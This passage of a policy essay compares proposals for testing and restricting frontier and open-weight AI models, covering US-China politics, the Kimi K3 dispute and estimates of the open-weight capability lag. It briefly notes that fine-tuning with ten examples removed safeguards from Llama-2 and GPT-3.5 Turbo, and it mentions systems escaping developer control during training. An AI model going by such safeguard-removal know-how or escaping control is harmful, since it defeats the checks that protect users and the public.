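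In the July post on Anthropic's website, he explains that testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He had proposed outside tests for trailing models as well as leading ones in his June essay. In July he adds that testing would have to be global to work, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks this may be possible because China, too, has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

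| | MIRI draft | Universal testing |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Computing used in training | Ability of the finished model |
| When the check takes place | Before and during training | Before release |
| What leaders may still do | Run the models they already have | Train anything, and release what passes |
| What inspectors need to see | Chips, code, data and researchers | The model |
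| Models that stay inside a company | Covered | Not covered, unless the rule extends to internal use |

The proposals differ so much partly because they address different dangers. A test before release happens early enough to keep a hacking tool off the internet, but too late to stop a system that escapes its developer's control during training or helps build its successor without ever being released. Someone who worries mainly about misuse therefore has little reason to want the MIRI limits, while someone who expects superintelligence soon will find the tests inadequate.

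Testing also needs consequences. In July Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. His November principles would let an authority block a model, but only if its developer is at or near the frontier. Unless the authority can also block followers' models, a follower could fail the test and publish its model anyway.

For open weights, the testers would have to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, since users can easily remove them. The threshold may also need to be lower, to provide the wider margin that Tse and colleagues recommend. On an index where closed models need special safeguards at 100, open ones might need them at 95. But their framework covers only models whose risky abilities approach or match the current frontier, so a model can fall outside it as the frontier advances. A rule meant to bind followers would do better to keep the wider margin but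 measure it from a fixed level.

### The cost to harmless developers

Most developers will never build anything that could cause a catastrophe, and many people and companies depend on open models to handle private data, work in less common languages or do independent research. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, warns that premature restrictions would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics extend the familiar complaint that regulation may entrench incumbents to scrutiny of open models. Amodei denies that he ever sought protection from competition. He may well be sincere, but a badly drawn rule would protect Anthropic whatever he intended.

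The best reply is to bind a follower only when its model crosses the threshold. A company could sign today and have no further obligations until then. Amodei would fully exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Toh and Jain would keep open weights for models designed for learning and for some models used in research, and withhold them only for models at or near the frontier. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shares the worry about favouring large companies but still recommends regulating capability and risk rather than openness alone.

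Developers near the threshold must still pay for tests to find out whether they are above it. That cost seems acceptable if a cheap first test can clear most models.

The MIRI draft is more vulnerable to this objection because it counts chips as well as models. A university with three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would have 24 chips, enough to fall under the registration rule even if it used them only for medical research. The university could continue its work, but under supervision and perhaps with its chips in someone else's building. Scher and colleagues accept such restrictions because they think the alternative may be extinction. Readers who think extinction is much less likely will find the restrictions excessive.

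### Would the rules fix the ranking?

A stop may keep developers in their current order, which benefits the leaders. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported on 14 September that the Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, had called Amodei's pacing plan a "Cold War playbook". The editorial accused him of trying to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Two days later, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) cited Chinese experts who believed that the American camps for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

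The newspaper was attacking the pacing plan, not universal testing or the MIRI draft, and it was partly right. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay proposing the plan also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei had also written in July that his primary concern was an authoritarian government with more powerful models than America's. Keeping China behind is thus an open purpose of the chip controls. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge and takes Amodei's safety worries seriously, remarked that pacing need not end the West's dominance because China is too far behind.

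Whether restraint itself fixes the ranking depends on how the rule works. Suppose that on some index of ability the leaders stand at 100, the followers at 95 and a newcomer at 80, and that each would otherwise gain one point a month. After a year, their best models would score as follows:

| Rule | Leaders | Followers | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops at once | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 106 | 101 | 86 |
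| Everyone stops on reaching 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Nobody trains a new model above 90, but old models stay in use | 100 | 95 | 90 |

The first two rules preserve every gap between developers. The third binds each developer only when it reaches the threshold, so the followers catch up after five months, and a leader who proposed it could hardly be accused of protecting its position. Testing above a fixed threshold is even milder, because it stops only the models that fail.

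The MIRI draft resembles the fourth rule. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback, and the United States would give up the chance to extend that lead. But companies that had trained large models before the agreement could keep running them, while latecomers could not train comparable ones. China would at least have a seat on the Executive Council and a veto. India would have neither unless the Council admitted it, so the draft might do more to lock in the advantage of the United States and China over other countries than the American advantage over China.

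Chip controls weaken the reply that followers may advance freely up to the threshold, because permission to reach 100 does little for a Chinese company that cannot get the chips to do so. Amodei presents the controls and the tests as responses to different threats, so China could in principle accept the tests while opposing the controls. But he also says the controls help against misuse by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. A lower threshold for open weights raises a similar problem, because it would mostly bind followers, and at 95 it would bind them before they had caught up.

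A rule can favour the leaders and still be necessary, so none of this makes the danger less real. But a global rule needs China's consent, and China has less reason to agree to one that keeps its companies behind.

### States that refuse

The MIRI draft gives governments a reason to join, because members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside. If a country went ahead anyway, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, the draft permits cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Other members promise not to retaliate for such actions. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

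These threats might deter a small country, although the nuclear precedent is mixed. Scher and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. They believe even one superintelligence would be too many, so their agreement would have to work without exception.

The threats are hardly credible against the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and either could block an inspection of itself, because a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected secret site at 24 hours' notice) needs the consensus of the Executive Council, on which both sit. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services, and on whistleblowers who would receive asylum, to find what inspectors might miss. Scher and colleagues also expect nearly all other countries to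 follow once both powers agree, which seems plausible. But China would have to be persuaded at the start, because the coalition that could put pressure on it would not exist until it joined.

Universal testing requires less of a government, but other countries have fewer ways to respond if one refuses. If a state lets its developers publish untested models, other countries can stop their own businesses from using them, but by Amodei's own argument this does nothing about criminals. They can also try to keep chips and distilled outputs from those developers beforehand, but this may make the state less willing to cooperate.

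A treaty may not be the only way to bind these followers. Five of the six main open-weight developers are Chinese, and the sixth, Mistral, falls under the EU's AI Act. If China decided for its own reasons to require, under its own law, that models above a fixed threshold be tested before release, it would bind all five without conceding anything to the United States. Z.ai helped write the open-weight framework, which suggests that at least one of the five might not object.

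## The case against restraint while followers stay free

Some people accept that followers will catch up and that binding them would require China's consent, and conclude that nobody should slow down. President Trump argues that if America slows down, it will give its lead to China. Advocates of open models argue that capabilities will spread whatever anyone does, that restricting them drives their use out of sight, and that the effort should go into defences. Opponents of a slowdown may still disagree about Chinese models, as they did in the summer of 2026.

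### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had caught up with American models released only weeks earlier and cost much less. Four days after K3's release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials were reviving attempts to keep American companies from using such models.

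In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and the White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials opposed to regulation stopped both plans, but some of them later left. By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

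Fears about hacking had helped revive the idea of a ban. On 23 July, however, British and American government testers reported that K3's hacking skills were well below those of other frontier models. The administration's public complaint that week was about theft. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to changes in its architecture. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) pointed out that officials also defended open models and ordinary distillation.

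The industry letter followed on 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the early signatories, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend after first abstaining. Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 companies and organisations. The signatories include Amazon, Mistral, EleutherAI and businesses that use open models, such as DoorDash, but none of the main Chinese developers. Shepard (2026) observed that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, and that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales.

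Anthropic refused to sign. In the company's reply, posted on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected their claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He also opposed a ban, because the legitimate American businesses it would restrict are unlikely to be the criminals. He added that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army, which no rule about open weights would affect. Anthropic would gain from a ban on its cheap rivals and Nvidia gains from their spread, so we can't judge who was right from their motives.

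The administration did not impose the ban. The White House's voluntary testing framework, finished by early August, states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating separately about Chinese models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, attributed the reversal to an outcry from Silicon Valley, after which the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a ban would have been difficult to enforce anyway, since companies can download the weights and run them privately.

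American companies also had a lot to lose. In August, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) took these figures from a 20 November congressional report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China. The committees recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, and strengthening defences. Uren preferred the first recommendation and found the report vague about the specific risks of using Chinese models.

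By mid-November, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted or punished the models' developers, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. However, Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that on 16 November the administration announced limits on remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres now need a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported on 3 December that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

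So far, Washington has restricted the computing power behind Chinese models but not the models. Chip controls have advanced furthest of the three measures Amodei proposed in July. Companies are doing much of the work against distillation themselves, and the government has not made safety tests mandatory for open models.

### The argument from competition

Trump objected that slowing AI work would give China an advantage, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*. This objection is stronger the shorter the American lead. In the report "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model had cut the lead from between six and eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot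 AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes the passage.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If Fedasiuk is right, Amodei's plan leaves them very little room to do so. A three-week lead would be shorter than the six-week postponement Anthropic has already made.

The estimate depends on which ability is measured, however. The British and American testers' finding suggests that K3 was further behind in hacking than in general rankings. According to one American developer, a model from Z.ai matched Claude Mythos's hacking skills five months after Anthropic disclosed them. The lead could well be weeks in one skill and months in another, so a pause meant to contain hacking risks should depend on the lead in hacking.

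Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reaches the same conclusion as Trump without relying on Trump's premise. In July he told Axios there was "zero possibility" of China driving American companies off the road (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). When CBS News asked him in September whether AI should slow down and what that would mean for competition with China, he answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (The Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Taken literally, that would rule out slowing down even if China agreed to do the same.

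Huang does accept some limits. He said Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, and in April, after the news about Mythos, he called for talks with China on what not to use AI for, according to The Star's *Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026). His view of the danger seems to have changed over the summer. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) compares his advice that laboratories pace themselves if they felt out of control with his claim, weeks later, that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. If the risk is zero, slowing down to reduce it is pointless whether or not anyone is catching up.

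The disagreement is therefore partly about followers and partly about risk. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by a and raises the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by b. Let C be the harm of the catastrophe and L the harm of the Chinese lead. Slowing is worthwhile if

a × C > b × L.

If slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as the Chinese lead. On Huang's estimate of zero, slowing down does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, so it has no benefit to weigh against a Chinese lead. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would mean human extinction will accept a very large increase in the chance of a Chinese lead. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies try to prevent,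 so in his view a slowdown that lasted too long would also do less to prevent catastrophe, and could even make it more likely.

Both b and L are easy to exaggerate. A company five months ahead that pauses for six weeks still leads, though by less. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. A country with better test scores still needs factories, minerals and energy to produce drones. He also objects that Amodei fears AI in general will escape human control but assumes Chinese AI will obey the state that built it. And he cites a warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American projects if it believed a decisive American lead was close, so going faster also has geopolitical risks.

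### Is a delay worthless if followers catch up?

Followers will catch up, so any delay from restraint is temporary. How much the delay achieves depends on how long defenders need to prepare and whether they start in time.

Suppose a leader develops a model that can break into a widely used kind of software, and a follower will publish an equally capable one five months later. If the leader withholds its model but lets the software's makers use it, they can begin repairs at once. The public is exposed from the day attackers get the capability until the repairs are finished:

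| Time needed for repairs | Exposure if the leader publishes at once | Exposure if the follower publishes after five months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | 100% |
| 8 months | 8 months | 3 months | 63% |
| 60 months | 60 months | 55 months | 8% |

The delay helps most when repairs take about as long as the lag or less. If they take years, a five-month delay makes little difference. If the software's makers learn of the problem only when the follower publishes, the exposure begins later but lasts just as long. An opponent of restraint could reasonably argue that defenders will waste the interval, but that is a claim about defenders' conduct, which the follower's arrival does not prove.

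Restrictions can also delay a follower's arrival. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Moonshot who say the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quotes Chinese experts who said that American restrictions would not halt China's technological progress. They may well be right, but restrictions can still slow that progress.

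### Defences in place of restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience. They think attempts to limit who can obtain powerful models will fail as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and they would rather strengthen society's defences. Much of that protection has to lie outside the model, because a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

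Such defences also work against models from Moonshot or any other developer that hasn't signed a commitment. But they take time to build, and a delay provides some of that time. A government can pursue both restraint and defences unless restraint uses up money or attention that the defences need. Anyone arguing for resilience *instead of* restraint therefore has to show that restraint does harm of its own.

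Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up.

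The survey shows what people do when a prohibited tool is still easy to get. That applies well to leaders-only restraint, because a customer whom Anthropic turns away can download a model from Z.ai. It applies much less well to a rule binding every developer, because customers can't download unpublished weights. Smuggling shows that some chips get past chip controls, but Gomes would need to compare that amount with what the controls stop.

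He also argues that restricting weights does not address the weakest point, which is fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Researchers used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the OpenAI model, they needed only ten examples and less than 20 cents. Keeping a model closed is therefore not enough to make it safe, but it lets OpenAI suspend a customer who removes the safeguards, which Meta cannot do with an open model.

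His most persuasive point is about countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. Smaller open models run on ordinary servers, so countries without those processors can adapt AI to their own languages and institutions without sending data abroad. A capability threshold would exempt most such models, but that would help these countries little if the models they needed most were above it.

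Gomes makes one of the main arguments against restricting weights, but he would still supervise open models through the hardware they run on. He proposes chips that can prove what they are running, limits on large jobs that provide no such proof, and an international body with a role like the IAEA's in nuclear inspection. These measures would bind developers and users everywhere. Like the MIRI draft, they would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments, so they would be difficult to carry out without China. Existing chips would also remain a problem.

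### Attackers and defenders

NVIDIA and the other signatories of the open letter argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They also admit that modified versions of open models are hard to trace.

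Their argument shows that defenders need access, but not that everyone does. A developer can give defenders a closed model first, while attackers have no access to it. Open weights still have advantages for defence. A hospital can test its own systems without sending confidential code to a supplier, and a security researcher unknown to Anthropic doesn't need anyone's approval. But attackers also get this privacy and freedom from approval.

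It also matters who gets the model first. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program with a fault that a new model can find. If everyone gets the model on the same day and 90 per cent of the organisations install the repair within a month, attackers still have 1,000 targets. If the program's maker gets the model first and 99 per cent install the repair before attackers catch up, 100 targets remain. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why having many defenders may not help if the slow ones remain exposed.

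In a recent case that fits this worry, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) with a DeepSeek model behind it. The banks could have run the same tool on themselves, but its availability did not prevent the break-ins. Still, we cannot tell from one incident whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, because attacks that these models helped to prevent rarely make the news.

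The answer probably depends on the danger. A software company can send one fix to millions of computers, which gives defenders a chance to keep up. Amodei doubts that defenders could keep up in biology. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but published weights can't be recalled, so the protections would come too late. The prerelease tests Amodei wants would show what a model can do for an attacker, but not how quickly hospitals and banks would fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

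## How far behind open-weight and other trailing models are

How much time the leaders' restraint can gain on its own depends on the capability lag. The examples so far have assumed a lag of five months, and most estimates published since late 2025 fall between two and eight months. Careful estimates can differ by months because testers use different tasks, compare different models and measure the lag from different starting points.

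### Months and points

Testers measure how far a model trails the frontier either in months or in points. For the lag in months, they count back to when a leading model first reached the trailing model's current score.

A table published on 29 May 2026 by Epoch AI allows both calculations. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score for each model. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6. The first leading model above that level was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The lag was therefore 153 days, or five months. On the day K2.6 came out, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by about 15 points a year, and at that pace 6.1 points take

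6.1 / 15 × 12 ≈ 4.9 months.

The two figures agree here, but they can diverge quickly. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to nearly 8 points, or about six months of progress, while the lag grew by three days. The lag is counted from the date when leaders passed the follower's level, which a leader's new release doesn't change.

A small difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April with a score of 149.94. GPT-5 had scored 150.00 the previous August, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. Another tenth of a point would have put it ahead of GPT-5 and taken months off its lag. Epoch's range of uncertainty for GLM-5.1 runs from about 148 to 157, so a lag calculated from one pair of models can easily be wrong by months.

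### How Epoch reaches four months

Epoch repeated the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 to avoid relying on a single pair of models. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag, which averaged four months over the period.

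Epoch uses bootstrapping to decide what counts as significantly better. It draws new sets of results at random from its benchmark scores, allowing the same result to come up more than once, and recalculates the index for each set. If the open-weight model beats an older leading model in at least 5 per cent of the sets, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

This rule favours followers. Suppose K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and December's GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5 per cent of the sets, but beat the leading models of 5 February in less than 5 per cent. Epoch would then count K2.6 as level with the frontier of 4 February, and its lag on 20 April would be 75 days instead of 153. When Epoch requires the follower's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

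Six months also fits the average gap better. That gap was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), or a little over six months at 15 points a year. Six months is probably the better figure for estimating how long a stop would keep followers from reaching a given level. A hospital that wants to know how soon attackers might plausibly have a new skill has more reason to plan for four months.

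A lag averaged over days also tends to be longer than one measured on release day, because the follower's model keeps ageing until a better one replaces it. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

### The estimates side by side

Raschka's comparison, the newest, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight release, he measures the lag behind the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. K3's lag is well above the "matter of weeks" that Fedasiuk inferred in July.

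The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students taking the same exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit its test results, using a scale on which 200 more points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In its evaluation of 1 May 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times in ten. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

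*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking. It uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The short tasks range from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience, and each model gets five attempts. The best-documented network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

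Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and got as far on the network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, matching took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

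Two other estimates concern hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. That length had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months on Epoch's separate hacking index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026.

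In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for general ability and hacking.

| Source and date | Tasks | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Best open-weight model against the frontier, daily since 2023 | 3 months |
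| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, April 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | Open and closed models | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, 1 May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 29 May 2026 | General index | Best open-weight model against the frontier, daily since January | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI, 8 July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
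| CAISI, 8 July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Four benchmarks for agents | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 against the frontier | 6–7 months |
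| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |

Many of the benchmarks and models recur across these eleven rows, so the rows are not independent measurements. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a lag of four to eight months, but takes it from other groups' data, so it adds little evidence.

Gaps in points are harder still to compare across sources. On the index Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which is 92 per cent of Claude's score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, written a few days earlier, cites another index from the same firm, on which the two models scored 65 and 47, putting Kimi at 72 per cent of Claude's score. That index had recently changed its benchmarks, and one addition tests how often a model makes things up. Neither percentage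 shows how many months separate the models.

### One model with four different lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier vary widely with the test used. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models about two months old. It was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks. On AISI's simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier in hacking even at release, so V4 Pro's lag there was more than seven months.

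CAISI's scores, in per cent, show where the model falls behind:

| Benchmark | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Only to a few outsiders | 46 | 63 | 79 |
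| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4 Pro matches or nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics and science tests, but it is 16 or 17 points behind on the last two. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, whereas CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

A developer can raise a model's public benchmark score by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test, without improving it as much on other tasks. Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy. Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the tests at some cost to its performance elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, but Epoch also warns that open-weight models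 tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

Tuning is only part of the explanation. The mathematics test can no longer separate good models, because they all score above 90 per cent on it. The private tests also contain different kinds of work. V4 Pro scored only about 32 per cent on CAISI's benchmark of hacking puzzles, against 46 for Opus 4.6, even though that benchmark is public.

GLM-5.2 followed a similar pattern two months later. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When CAISI tested the models on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. GLM-5.2 showed no measurable improvement over V4 Pro on that benchmark.

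Earlier estimates of the gap also depended on the test used. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks, open models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 fell short on those tasks, but Cloutier and colleagues identify it as the model that caught up with o1.

### Short tasks and long ones

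AISI found a longer lag on the network attack than on the short tasks, possibly because small weaknesses accumulate over many steps. Suppose a leading model gets each of 32 steps right 98 per cent of the time and a follower 95 per cent. The leader would complete the whole attack 52 per cent of the time (0.98^32) and the follower 19 per cent (0.95^32).

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks.

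An older evaluation also shows a lag that mathematics scores alone would have hidden. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 per cent on a mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5. But when it had to exploit security flaws by operating software itself, it scored 51 per cent, while GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4 scored about 66 per cent.

The lag is also longer in some fields besides hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from September 2026 in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on this test.

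### Which leader to compare

Cloutier and colleagues' claim that catch-up times halve depends heavily on their choice of reference models. They start the era of agents with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months, a little over half the 8.5 months of the previous era. But GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured that way, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Because there are only three eras and the result for the last one depends on the reference model, it is more believable that catch-up times are falling than that they are halving.

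They also measure how long followers take to match the first leading model of an era, and by then the leaders have moved on. When K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was already six weeks old. Epoch, which compares followers with the whole history of the frontier, found a slightly longer average lag for early 2026 than for January 2023 to October 2025. Both findings can be right, since followers may match each new kind of model faster while staying about as far behind the newest one.

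### Country and openness

News reports often treat the lag of Chinese models and the lag of open-weight models as the same thing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, about a Mozilla report of September 2026, does so in its title. CAISI's charts compare American and Chinese models, while AISI and Epoch compare open and closed ones. The results have been similar because the best open-weight models have been Chinese.

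Epoch's May table lets us separate the two. In each row below, the lag runs from the first leading model with a higher score:

| Follower | Country and access | Score | First leading model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | China, open | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
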